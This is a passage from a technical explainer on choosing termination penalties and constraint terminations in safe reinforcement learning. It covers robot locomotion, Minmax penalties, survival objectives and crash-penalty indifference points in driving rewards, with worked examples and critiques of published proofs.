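The team then tested the policies on the real robot, which had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as itself. It succeeded in 79% of attempts overall, but in only 42.5% when climbing the stairs sideways, where it often didn't try. The researchers also trained a version that treated following the speed command as a limit, so staying still when told to move counted as a violation. This raised sideways success to 85% and the average to 91%, but it also raised the time spent above the torque limit from 0.5% to 1.7%. When staying still is the easiest way to respect every limit, cutting future reward can discourage the robot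 from moving, just as a large penalty can.

### Later uses and criticisms

One extreme violation makes mᵢ large, which leaves ordinary violations with almost no effect on δ. *SoloParkour* (2024) reduces this problem by taking the square root of each violation. A violation one hundredth as large as the maximum then produces a tenth of the maximum termination probability instead of a hundredth.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used the method for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, under lunar gravity. The robot placed the end of its arm within about 4 centimetres of the target on average. Their follow-up, *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), reduced the error to 3.2 centimetres. In simulation, the new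 robot never broke a hard limit and spent as little as a tenth as much time beyond its soft limits as one trained without limits.

The 2026 paper also identifies several weaknesses in the method. For example, multiplying the reward by 1 − δ shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Suppose a robot earns 1 for its task and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. If it also exceeds a torque limit and δ is 0.25, the total becomes −1.5, so breaking the limit has improved its reward. This is a milder form of the incentive to die early. The researchers replace each penalty with a positive reward for the opposite behaviour, such as exp(−ψ/μ) for a power use of ψ, where μ is a scaling constant. This reward never falls below zero and is highest when the robot uses no power.

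They present this as a general rule against penalties, but it is stricter than necessary. If the robot earned 5 for the task and lost 3 for power, its total of 2 would fall to 1.5, as it should. The incentive reverses only if the total reward is negative. Making every term positive is still a sensible precaution, because a designer can't easily check the total for every state the robot might enter.

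Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also point out that δ depends only on the worst violation, so a robot already far above its torque limit can exceed its speed limit by a comparable amount without increasing δ. They warn that soft limits strongly discourage violations but don't guarantee that the agent will avoid them. If a small violation brings enough extra reward, the best policy under this objective will commit it.

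The method scales each violation by the largest one anywhere in the task, which causes a different problem when the task has several stages. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) describes training a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. If a limit allows errors of half a metre during the approach, for example, an error of one centimetre during the grip produces only 2% of the maximum termination probability, although the grip is where precision matters most.

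The researchers replaced each of these limits with a loose one that always applied and a tight one that applied only around contact, each with its own scale. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. When they used a single limit instead, it failed in the way they had predicted.

### Survival as the objective

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, asked what problem methods of this kind actually solve. They give each step a continuation probability α, which falls as the violation c grows:

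α = exp(−λc)

The constant λ sets how strict the method is. The method multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by α, so α has the same role as 1 − δ in CaT. The researchers show that this corresponds to maximising the reward earned while "alive", subject to a minimum probability of surviving until a random time.

Their analysis also gives a use for the constant that caused trouble in the platform level. Adding κ to every reward adds exactly κ times the survival probability to the objective, when both are on the same scale. A designer can therefore raise κ to give the agent a stronger incentive to stay within its limits. A reward of 1 − f, where f is the effort of a movement, already includes this incentive, because the agent collects the 1 only while it survives.

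With "virtual termination", the simulator and the controller continue after the modelled death, but the agent gets no credit for later rewards. The training term that discourages the policy from moving too far from a reference policy also continues to apply. The alternative treats the death as an absorbing state, so both the reward and this term stop.

Milosevic and colleagues tested virtual termination on a simulated human body with 90 muscles, with limits on measures such as joint torque and the force of each footstep. The resulting walking was as realistic as the best produced by an existing specialised method. Virtual termination reached its best result after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the other method, and training was much more stable.

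The survival probability doesn't limit total harm. Suppose λ is 1. A policy that always causes a total violation of 1 has a survival probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%. A policy that causes no violation 37% of the time and a total violation of 1,000 the rest of the time has about the same survival probability, but its average violation is about 630. Once the agent's survival weight is close to zero, further violations barely reduce its return. A task with a fixed allowance for total harm needs a cost limit instead.

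### When someone else ends the episode

In these methods, the designer knows the limits and calculates the termination probability. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, studied agents that an outside observer can stop for reasons the agent doesn't know, such as a passenger who takes over from a self-driving car. They assume that the observer adds up the costs of the agent's actions and stops it at each step with probability

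1 / (1 + exp(b − C))

where C is the total cost so far and b measures the observer's patience. If b is 4, the probability is about 2% when C is 0 and 50% when C reaches 4.

A passenger who takes over after the tenth sharp turn is reacting to all ten, so penalizing only the last action would mislead the agent. One method instead estimates a cost for each action, using both the moments when an observer stopped the agent and those when the observer let it continue. It then discounts future reward according to the estimated chance of a stop. In a driving game and a set of simplified Atari games, this worked significantly better than a direct penalty for termination.

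### Hard limits or a chance to recover

Suppose a robot stumbles and breaks a limit. It can regain its balance at once or continue to stumble for five more steps. With a hard limit, both choices earn 0 future reward, so the robot has no reason to recover. If each step of the stumble instead cuts future reward by 20% (δ = 0.2), recovering at once keeps 80% of it, and continuing keeps only 26%. The robot therefore learns to recover, but it also learns that an occasional stumble is acceptable.

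*System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23.5-kilogram robotic bicycle with a heavy, movable upper body. The robot can balance, hop on its rear wheel, flip forwards and jump onto a table one metre high. Landing too hard or drawing too much power could damage it immediately, with no chance to recover, so a training episode in simulation ends as soon as the robot exceeds a hard limit on landing speed, power, motor torque, wheel speed or joint position, or hits the ground with its body.

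The researchers set the other rewards so that the average step earned positive reward, and sometimes added a bonus for staying alive. The robot therefore loses reward when an episode ends early, which this method requires. They also avoided the failure that Chane-Sane and colleagues had seen with hard limits by starting with loose limits and tightening them as the robot improved, so it could earn reward before it had to land gently. The finished policies worked on the real robot without further training, and it completed 15 table jumps in a row.

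Tightening a hard limit during training and raising the termination probability of a soft one both let the agent make mistakes early on. By the end of training, the bicycle's limits don't let the agent trade a violation for more reward, while Solo-12 still loses at most a quarter of its future reward for a step that breaks only a soft limit. The experiments used different robots and tasks, so they don't show which method is better in general.

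The choice between a soft and a hard limit also depends on the machine. Chane-Sane and colleagues set a soft limit on motor torque for Solo-12, a light walking robot that could briefly exceed the limit and correct itself. Bokser and colleagues set a hard limit for the bicycle, whose motors together draw up to 4.5 kilowatts just before a jump.

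## How large the penalty must be

Ending the episode takes away the agent's future reward, which is sometimes enough to keep it out of danger. In the small platform level, an agent that falls into the pit loses the coin. If the jump fails 20% of the time, its expected return without a penalty is 7.5, so the safe detour, which returns 8, is already better. If the jump fails only 1% of the time, jumping is better unless the designer adds a penalty many times the value of the coin.

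### Why a rarer accident needs a larger penalty

With q for the probability of a fall and P for the penalty, the detour is the better choice when

8 > −0.5 + 10(1 − q) − qP

Solving for P gives

P > 1.5/q − 10

The 1.5 is the reward the agent saves by jumping, since the jump avoids 15 steps that each lose 0.1. The agent gets this saving on every jump but falls on only a fraction q of them. When it falls, it loses the coin, worth 10, and incurs the penalty P. The expected loss from falling equals the saving when q × (10 + P) = 1.5, so halving q doubles the total loss per fall needed to offset the saving.

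| Probability of a fall | Penalty above which the detour is better |
|---|---|
| 20% | None needed |
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 140 |
| 0.1% | 1,490 |
| 0.01% | 14,990 |

The threshold also depends on rewards unrelated to the pit. If the designer changes the step reward from −0.1 to −0.2 to make the agent hurry, the jump saves 3 instead of 1.5, and the threshold at q = 1% rises from 140 to 290.

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a way to make such numbers easier to judge. When actions have deterministic results, the penalty divided by the step penalty is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid a bad region. They also use this ratio as a multiplier to rank several kinds of harm. With a step reward of −0.1 and a multiplier of 30, for example, each step in a bad region gives −3, and each step in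 one of the worst regions gives 30 times that, or −90. In the platform level, a fall lowers the return by 150 in total, so the agent would take up to 1,500 extra steps to avoid a certain fall, but only 15 to avoid a 1% risk of one.

As q approaches 0, the threshold grows without limit, so no finite penalty deters every shortcut. A theorem guaranteeing that some finite penalty is sufficient must therefore rule out very small probabilities, most simply by assuming that nothing happens by chance.

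### A formula for tasks without chance

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that a car that can no longer brake in time will crash soon afterwards. They assume that there is a number H such that every dead end leads to an unsafe state within H steps. Every action has one certain result, and every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step for ever. They show that the best policy always chooses safe actions if

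C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the agent can collect at most r_max per step for H steps, followed by −C per step for ever. Its return is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever and collect at least r_min per step, for a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ).
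3. Requiring the first return to be lower than the second, and solving for C, gives the formula.

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99. Then C must exceed about 0.11 for H = 10 and about 1.73 for H = 100. Most programs instead end the episode and apply a single penalty. A penalty of C per step forever has a discounted total of C/(1 − γ), which is 100C here, so the equivalent single penalties are about 10.6 and 173. The second is larger because the agent can collect up to 63.4 in discounted reward in the 100 steps before it fails, and by then discounting has reduced the penalty to 36.6% of its size. Dividing 63.4 by 0.366 gives 173.

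The required penalty depends on the level of the rewards as well as their range. If they run from −1 to 0 instead, the lump sum for H = 10 rises from 10.6 to about 111, because failing now also spares the agent up to 100 in future losses. If they run from 0.9 to 1, the formula gives a negative C, so the agent would avoid the unsafe state without any penalty.

The proof has an off-by-one error. It counts the H steps from the unsafe action, but the definition counts them from the dead end that the action leads to, one step later. Replacing H with H + 1 corrects this and raises 10.6 to 11.7.

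Thomas and colleagues built the formula into a learning algorithm, which takes r_min and r_max from the rewards collected so far and recalculates C as training continues. The algorithm also learns a model of how the robot moves and simulates a few steps ahead, so the agent can learn from simulated failures as well as real ones. The true H is unknown, so they tried 5 and 10, and 10 worked slightly better. A longer simulation would be more likely to include the failure, but errors in the model accumulate with each step.

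The experiments used four simulated robots. Three must not fall over, and the fourth must not touch the ground with its head. The experiments left out the usual bonus for staying alive, which would have rewarded safety indirectly. The method had far fewer violations than several other safe learning methods and earned comparable returns.

The theory also covers imperfect models if the agent considers a set of predictions that includes the true next state and assumes the worst one will come true. In practice, averaging the predictions worked better. The researchers think assuming the worst made the agent too conservative to explore well.

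### Time to failure and the agent's horizon

Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for a penalty p that the agent pays once. They too exclude chance and assume that failure follows within a fixed time T once the agent has left the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can avoid failure for ever. Their theorem states that a finite threshold p* exists and that every optimal policy is safe for any larger penalty. When time passes in steps,

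p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

Here R is the highest reward available outside the kernel, and V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state in the kernel. r_out is the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead into the kernel, and r_in is the lowest reward for one that does.

The proof relies on the penalty affecting returns differently inside and outside the kernel. Outside the kernel, the agent fails within T steps whatever it does, so raising p by 1 lowers its best possible return by at least γᵀ, and a designer can make that return as low as necessary. Inside the kernel, the agent can always follow a safe policy that never incurs the penalty, so its best possible return has a lower bound that does not depend on p. Once p is large enough, leaving the kernel is therefore worse than any way of staying in it.

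Once the penalty p is large enough that the best policy never fails, raising p further does not change that policy's return, so the policy remains optimal. It also earns the most reward of all safe policies, so in theory the designer loses no reward by setting p higher than necessary.

With rewards from 0 to 1, a V_min of 0, γ = 0.99 and T = 10, the threshold is about 12.7. This is 1 more than the other formula's corrected figure of 11.7, because here the agent can also collect a reward in the failure state.

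Dividing by γᵀ has the greatest effect on the required penalty. Massiani and colleagues define the agent's horizon τ by γ = e^(−1/τ), so 1/γᵀ equals e^(T/τ). The required penalty therefore grows exponentially with T/τ, the time to failure divided by the horizon. The table gives e^(T/τ) for several cases.

| Discount factor | Horizon | Failure after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
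| 0.9 | About 10 steps | 2.9 | 38,000 | 8 × 10²² |
| 0.99 | About 100 steps | 1.1 | 2.7 | 152 |
| 0.999 | About 1,000 steps | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

If a failure is 500 steps away, an agent with γ = 0.9 can't learn to avoid it from any penalty that a computer could sensibly use. Raising γ or penalising an earlier state works much better in such a case.

A designer can rarely calculate p*, because that requires knowing the viability kernel and the value of the best safe policy. Massiani and colleagues offer the formula mainly as a guide to which changes call for a larger penalty. For example, if the agent can continue after a failure, the penalty must also outweigh any reward the agent can earn afterwards. Their guarantee applies only when the designer tolerates no risk.

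### The Minmax penalty

Neither formula covers the 1% jump in the platform level, because the jump's result depends on chance. Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for chance in *ROSARL*, which studies undiscounted tasks that end in a safe or unsafe terminal state. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending from every state. By this definition, even a safe policy may sometimes fail on slippery ground.

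The goal is a penalty that works for every reward function with rewards between R_min and R_max. It is built from two properties of the environment, the diameter D and the controllability K. D is the longest expected time to reach a terminal state, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to reach one. K measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their probabilities of ending safely differ the most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

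The size of the penalty, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

(R_max − R_min) × D/K

or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger.

To see why this is enough, suppose that the policy with the highest return is not the safest one. From some state, a safer policy then has a chance of failure that is lower by at least K. The riskier policy can make up for this only by earning more ordinary reward, and the most it can gain is the difference between R_max and R_min over D steps. A penalty of M costs it at least K × M more than it costs the safer policy. If M is greater than the Minmax penalty, the riskier policy can't have the highest return after all. (The argument requires 0 to lie between R_min and R_max.)

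Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a chain of four states. The agent starts in s0 and should reach the goal s3 without entering the unsafe state s1. One action leads from s0 to s2 and the other to s1, but with probability p each action has the other's effect. From s2, both actions lead to the goal with probability 1 − p and leave the agent in s2 with probability p. Each move has a reward of −1.

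When p is 0, the agent can reach the goal in two moves, for a return of −2, or the unsafe state in one move, for a return of −1. It therefore goes to the unsafe state unless the penalty there exceeds 2. The formula also gives 2, since D is 2, K is 1 and rewards range from −1 to 0.

With some randomness, K falls to 1 − 2p, and the Minmax penalty rises to 2.5 for p = 0.1 and to 4 for p = 0.25. At p = 0.5, the two actions have identical effects, so K is 0 and no penalty can make the agent safer.

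### Is the formula exact?

A penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty can be enough to make the optimal policy safe, so the formula does not always give the exact threshold. The second half of the theorem states that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every reward function, which is false when the safest route also has the highest return. Suppose that p is 0 and reaching the goal gives +10 instead of −1. Rewards now range from −1 to 10, so the Minmax penalty is 22. Yet an agent that receives 0 for entering the unsafe state already prefers the goal, which gives a return of 9.

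The original chain is also a counterexample. For p = 0.25 and a penalty of M, the safer action has an expected return of −1.75 − 0.25M, and the riskier one has −0.58 − 0.75M. The safer action is better once M exceeds 2.33, which is less than the Minmax penalty of 4. The error in the published proof is in the step that uses controllability, which treats a difference between two failure probabilities as positive when it must be negative or zero.

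The definition of controllability also fails when two different policies are equally safe from every state. The difference between them is then 0, so K is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Such ties are common, since a robot that can go round a table on either side has two such policies. They occur even in the chain, where the choice of action in s2 makes no difference. Nangue Tasse and colleagues count only the "relevant" policies there and give K as 1 for deterministic tasks, so they apparently mean to ignore ties. Taking the minimum only over pairs of policies that differ in safety fixes the definition, and the argument that the penalty is large enough still holds.

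A sufficient penalty can still be far larger than necessary. If the detour and the jump are the only two policies in the platform level, D is 20, K is q and rewards range from −0.1 to 9.9. The Minmax penalty is then 200/q. For a 1% chance of a fall, that is 20,000, although any penalty above 140 would be enough. The formula gives such a large number because the penalty must be sufficient for every reward function in that range, including one that gives a reward of 9.9 for every step of the risky route.

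In a 2024 conference poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues amend the theory by defining the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that leads to safe optimal policies whatever the task rewards. They use the diameter and controllability only to set bounds on it. They also state that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Even the exact value would be based on the worst reward function in the range, so a particular task may need a much smaller penalty.

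### Estimating the penalty during training

Since the diameter and controllability are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty from numbers that most learning algorithms already produce:

1. The program keeps a record of the lowest and highest rewards so far, and of the lowest and highest value estimates. All four start at 0.
2. After each step, it sets the penalty to the highest value estimate minus the lowest.
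3. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with this penalty.
4. The learning algorithm then updates its policy and value estimates as usual.

The researchers reason that D × R_max and D × R_min are roughly the highest and lowest possible returns, so the range of value estimates can stand in for (R_max − R_min) × D. The rule leaves out controllability, but they expect accidents to make up for this in random environments, because each accident lowers the value estimates and so raises the penalty. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep this rule in the latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, and stress that it works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

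Accidents raise the penalty by an amount that depends on the most dangerous state the agent visits. If the agent fails from that state with probability m, the state's value is about −m times the penalty, ignoring other rewards. The penalty then settles at about V_max/(1 − m), where V_max is the highest value estimate. If m is 0.5, the penalty is twice V_max. If the state is a dead end, m is 1 and the penalty never settles, because the rule adds V_max again each time the estimate reaches the penalty. The penalty can't fall later, because the program stores the most extreme values it has seen.

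The rule can also give too small a penalty. In a platform level where the only danger is the 1% jump, the character might fall in a single step, without passing through a dead end. The highest value estimate would be about 10, next to the coin, and rare falls would barely lower the other estimates. The penalty would stay not far above 10, well short of 140, and the agent would keep jumping.

### The Minmax experiments

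The first test used the lava grid, where reaching the goal gives +1 and a random action replaces the agent's choice with 25% probability. The researchers compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5 with the learned penalty, averaging over 70 runs. Agents trained with small penalties often ended in the lava, while large penalties slowed learning. The learned penalty gave a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly.

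They then varied the probability of a slip. The learned penalties were roughly between 1 and 3, and were higher when slips were more common. The failure rate also rose, because the agent starts next to the lava and sometimes slips into it even under the best policy.

The harder test used the modified Safety Gym task with fatal collisions, in which a robot must reach a series of goals. The researchers added the Minmax rule to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared the combination with TRPO alone and with two methods designed to keep a separate cost within a limit, which they set to 0. They ran each method ten times, for more than eight million steps per run, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

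The other three methods learned to collect reward quickly at a high risk of collision. The Minmax agent collided far less often and still learned to reach the goals, but its return was lower. In a simpler task with one large hazard, it did about equally well when random actions replaced none, a quarter or half of its own.

These results are stronger evidence for using a larger penalty than for this way of choosing it. A collision gave the other agents a reward of only −1, while the published plots of return extend to 12.5. The comparison didn't include TRPO with a larger fixed penalty, which might have done just as well.

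The rule worked less well in the original Safety Gym task, where the robot can pass through a hazard and carry on. The agent received the penalty at every step inside a hazard. It still had fewer violations than the other methods, but it struggled to earn reward. Ten steps in a hazard brought ten times the penalty for a fatal collision, although in the theory the agent receives the penalty only once.

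### The price of an excessive penalty

The theorem that larger penalties do no harm concerns the best possible policy, but a larger penalty can make that policy harder for the agent to learn. Suppose a designer sets the penalty in the platform level to 14,000 to be safe. With the learning rate of one tenth from the lava grid, a single fall lowers the estimate for jumping by about 1,400, or 140 times the value of the coin. Even if the agent could learn to land the jump every time, it would then need 65 successful jumps in a row before the estimate again exceeded the return from the detour. It will rarely jump, because its estimates favour the detour.

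If a neural network stores the estimates, a few falls may make harmless jumps elsewhere in the level look just as bad. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

A large penalty can also leave the agent with too little information about danger. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safety paradox" in which a policy produces fewer examples of violations as it becomes safer, so the agent's estimate of which states are dangerous gets worse, and this eventually makes the policy less safe. The paper doesn't present this as a result about penalties, but a penalty that stops the agent from going near the pit would have the same effect on its data.

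Sometimes no penalty size gives a good result, because changing the penalty can shift the balance between two goals but can't give the agent the skill to achieve both. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports on a task from SafeLife, a game in which the agent has to fill in blue squares with living cells without disturbing the green patterns in its way. Of the agents trained with a range of penalties for side effects, some earned fairly high reward and others caused few side effects, but none did both. Every trained agent had a worse combined score than an agent that did nothing.

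### Smaller penalties that are still sufficient

A designer who knows more about the task can often use a smaller penalty. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, study robots that must reach a target before a time limit without violating constraints such as collision avoidance. The robots move deterministically, and a violation ends the episode. If α is the reward for reaching the target and λ is the penalty for a violation, they prove that, without discounting, λ > α is sufficient as long as the total deducted for fuel or time on the way is always less than α. A robot that crashes just as it reaches the target then has a negative return, while one that arrives safely has a positive return.

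With discounting, their condition for reaching the target as quickly as possible is

λ > α/γ^(t_max − t_c)

where t_max is the time limit and t_c is the shortest time in which a robot could reach the target if it ignored the constraints. For γ = 0.99, a limit of 200 steps and a shortest time of 50, the penalty has to be about 4.5 times the reward. The designer also has to keep any extra reward for approaching the target small.

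The designer doesn't know these quantities in advance, so Ni and colleagues obtain them by solving easier versions of the task. They first train the robots to reach the target quickly without constraints, which gives t_c. They then add the constraints and measure the highest cost of a safe trip, which the final reward function requires. Each stage starts from the policy learned in the previous one. In simulations with several robots, policies trained this way satisfied the constraints more often than policies trained with the original rewards or with weights chosen without the theory.

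A penalty coefficient from another task is useful only if the costs in both tasks are on the same scale. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent tries to visit as much of a grid as possible without entering holes. The penalty for each hole is its cost multiplied by a coefficient β. When the researchers lowered the cost of a hole to 2, they needed a larger β to get similar behaviour. They concluded that β should be inversely proportional to the scale of the cost.

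Designers can also apply the penalty to only some episodes. Jiang, Mai and colleagues include the cost accumulated so far in the agent's state and penalise only episodes that exceed the cost limit. The size of the penalty therefore does not affect the reward for episodes that stay within the limit.

### When no finite penalty is enough

Many current algorithms reward the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random, which helps it explore but rules out an exact guarantee of safety. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the threshold theorem of Massiani and colleagues to such agents and finds that a large penalty can make them only "δ-safe", meaning that a small chance of an unsafe action remains.

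The reason is that these agents choose each action with a probability that depends on its value but never reaches zero. Suppose that two actions differ only in a penalty P, and let α now stand for the weight on randomness. The agent takes the unsafe one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(P/α))

With α = 1, this probability is about 0.7% for a penalty of 5 and 0.005% for a penalty of 10. The designer can make it as small as necessary but not zero. Thomas and colleagues used a learning algorithm of this type, so their formula doesn't strictly apply to the agents they trained. Randomness also has an advantage, because it leads the agent to keep its distance from danger, since a random action would do more harm there.

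The shape of the penalty can cause a similar problem. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, typically match the original constraint exactly only when the coefficient is infinite. For example, suppose a violation of size x earns the agent a reward of x. With a squared penalty and coefficient ρ, the agent maximises x − ρx², so the best violation is 1/(2ρ), which is 0.05 for ρ = 10 and above zero for any finite ρ. If the penalty is ρx instead, any ρ above 1 makes the best violation exactly zero. A terminal penalty P is like this linear penalty, because the expected loss is P times the probability of failure. *CSPO* adds that large coefficients make the learning updates noisier and can lead to overly conservative behaviour.

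*The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason within a strict cost limit, considers what happens as the penalty grows without bound. As the penalty rises, the highest achievable return can only fall or stay the same. If it levels off at a finite value, the best policy in the limit must have zero probability of incurring the penalty, since any positive probability would drive its return to minus infinity. The argument applies to the platform level because the detour guarantees a return of 8, so the highest achievable return cannot fall below that.

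On a slippery grid where every route carries some risk of falling into lava, every policy's return falls without bound as the penalty grows, although for any large finite penalty a policy with a 1% risk still does better than one with a 10% risk. *The Weakest Link* recommends checking in advance that at least one policy can meet the limit, and does so by setting the limit using correct answers from a model already trained by imitation.

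A large penalty also has no effect if another part of the program cancels it. Constraints as Terminations, for example, multiplies both rewards and penalties by 1 − δ, where δ is the termination probability. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that a penalty disappears as δ approaches 1, so the size of the penalised quantity stops affecting the agent's reward. A designer who combines this method with a terminal penalty has to subtract the penalty after the multiplication. Otherwise, raising the penalty from 10 to 10,000 will change nothing when the agent breaks a hard limit.

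## When some risk is accepted: accident rates and cost limits

The theorems on sufficient penalties mostly assume that the agent can avoid failure completely, which few real tasks allow. Tomilin and colleagues contrast a nuclear reactor, which leaves no margin for error, with a self-driving car, which has to cope with unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors. The car can eliminate the risk of hitting someone only by staying parked. Once a designer accepts some risk, the penalty also determines how many successes offset one accident. The designer can calculate this number before training, and it is often far from what anyone would have chosen.

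### The indifference point

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, propose a check that requires only the reward function. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the return G for three trips: one that reaches the destination, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.
2. Find the probability of success, p, at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected return:

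   G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

3. Convert p into a distance. At this point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip covers half the route, so the distance per crash is

   (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

4. Compare the result with human drivers.

Suppose the route is 10 kilometres long, success gives +1, a crash gives −10 and staying parked gives 0. Driving then has a higher expected return than staying parked if the car's probability of success is above p = 10/11, which means ten successful trips for every crash, or 105 kilometres per crash. To demand 500,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to make the crash penalty about 50,000 times the reward for the trip.

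In the small platform level, the detour takes the place of the parked car. The designer knows the penalty P and solves for the probability of a fall, q:

8 = 9.5 − q(10 + P)

With P = 100, q is about 1.4%, or one fall in 73 jumps. Most people would find it easier to judge whether that rate is acceptable than whether 100 is the right penalty. The value of q also depends on the safe alternative. If there were no detour, and the only safe option were to wait for a 1,000-step time limit at a return of −100, q would rise to 99.5% with the same penalty. The agent would then jump even if it almost always fell.

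### What the check found in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading venues, and examined ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the return of a trip that crashes halfway with the return of staying parked. In seven of those nine, the trip that crashes has the higher return, so staying parked is never the better choice, however high the crash rate.

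The other two failed when the researchers compared them with human drivers. Drivers aged 16 and 17 have the most police-reported collisions per kilometre of any age group in the United States. The researchers multiplied these drivers' crash risk by 37 to estimate the risk for a drunk driver of the same age. Under all nine reward functions, a car that crashed as often as this drunk driver would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Under the strictest, this would hold even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

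These figures have some limitations. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by real-world standards. They also ignored discounting, although nearly all the original studies used it in training. The publications all date from before 2022, so they are weak evidence about current practice.

The penalties are probably low because researchers chose them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward this way until the agent drove satisfactorily. A severe crash penalty makes that harder, because an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it should stay parked, and then it gets no practice.

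Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the first approach with a quadrotor drone. Its comparison agents, which had penalties of 1 and 1,000 for leaving the safe set, started from a policy that could already follow a path.

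### Grading the risk before a collision

A driving agent that loses reward while it waits behind an obstacle can get a higher total reward by crashing, just as the Mario agent did by dying early. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) attribute this failure to rewards that penalise the collision but not the risky driving that leads to it. They add a penalty for each step the car spends too close to another vehicle or an obstacle.

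For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the part of the penalty that depends on speed is roughly

[1 + (x/r)²]⁻⁴

where x is the gap and r is the clearance the car should keep. The penalty is 1 at contact, 0.41 at half the clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. The researchers set r to the distance the car would cover if it accelerated for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then braked gently. With their settings, r is 9.7 metres at a speed of 6 metres per second and 4.1 metres at half that speed, so the agent can reduce the penalty by slowing down as well as by keeping its distance.

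A collision ends the episode and subtracts between 25 and 50 points, depending on the car's speed. The agent therefore has a reason to brake even when it can no longer avoid the crash. Running out of time carries no penalty, because a car sometimes has to wait.

The researchers trained agents with and without the risk penalty and tested them at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The table shows how the trips ended.

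| Traffic density | Collisions, without risk penalty | Collisions, with it | Off the road, without | Off the road, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by an average of 21 percentage points, or about two-fifths. Some cars that would have collided left the road instead, so the share of trips ending in either kind of accident fell by only 9 to 15 points.

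The indifference point may help explain why so many collisions remain. Reaching the goal earns up to 50 points, and a crash loses at most 50. If we ignore the smaller rewards along the way and count staying parked as 0, driving has the higher expected return whenever the car succeeds more than half the time. The graded penalty gives the agent earlier feedback about danger, but the rewards at the end of the trip still favor driving even when the risk of a crash is high.

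### Why no penalty reliably gives a chosen risk

Suppose a designer has used the check and settled on an acceptable risk of 1%. It would be convenient if some penalty made the agent take exactly that risk. Massiani and colleagues give a small counterexample. An agent in a safe state has two actions. One keeps it there with no reward. The other leads to failure but earns a reward of 1, followed one step later by a penalty p. The discount factor γ is 0.1, and the agent takes the risky action with probability θ. Its expected return is

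γθ(1 − γp)

The designer wants the discounted probability of failure, γθ, to be at most 0.01. The best policy within this limit takes the risky action 10% of the time, but no value of p gives this policy a higher return than all others. If p is below 10, the bracket is positive and the return is highest at θ = 1, where the agent always fails. If p is above 10, the return is highest at θ = 0. If p is exactly 10, the bracket is 0 and every value of θ gives the same return.

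(The calculation treats the choice as a single event. If an agent that stays put faces the same choice at the next step, the correct θ is about 9%, but all policies still tie at p = 10.)

A policy that uses up a non-zero risk allowance generally has to randomise between actions. Under ordinary reward maximisation, randomising is optimal only when the actions are equally good, and then every other mixture of them is optimal too. Achieving zero risk doesn't require such a tie, because any penalty above the threshold is enough.

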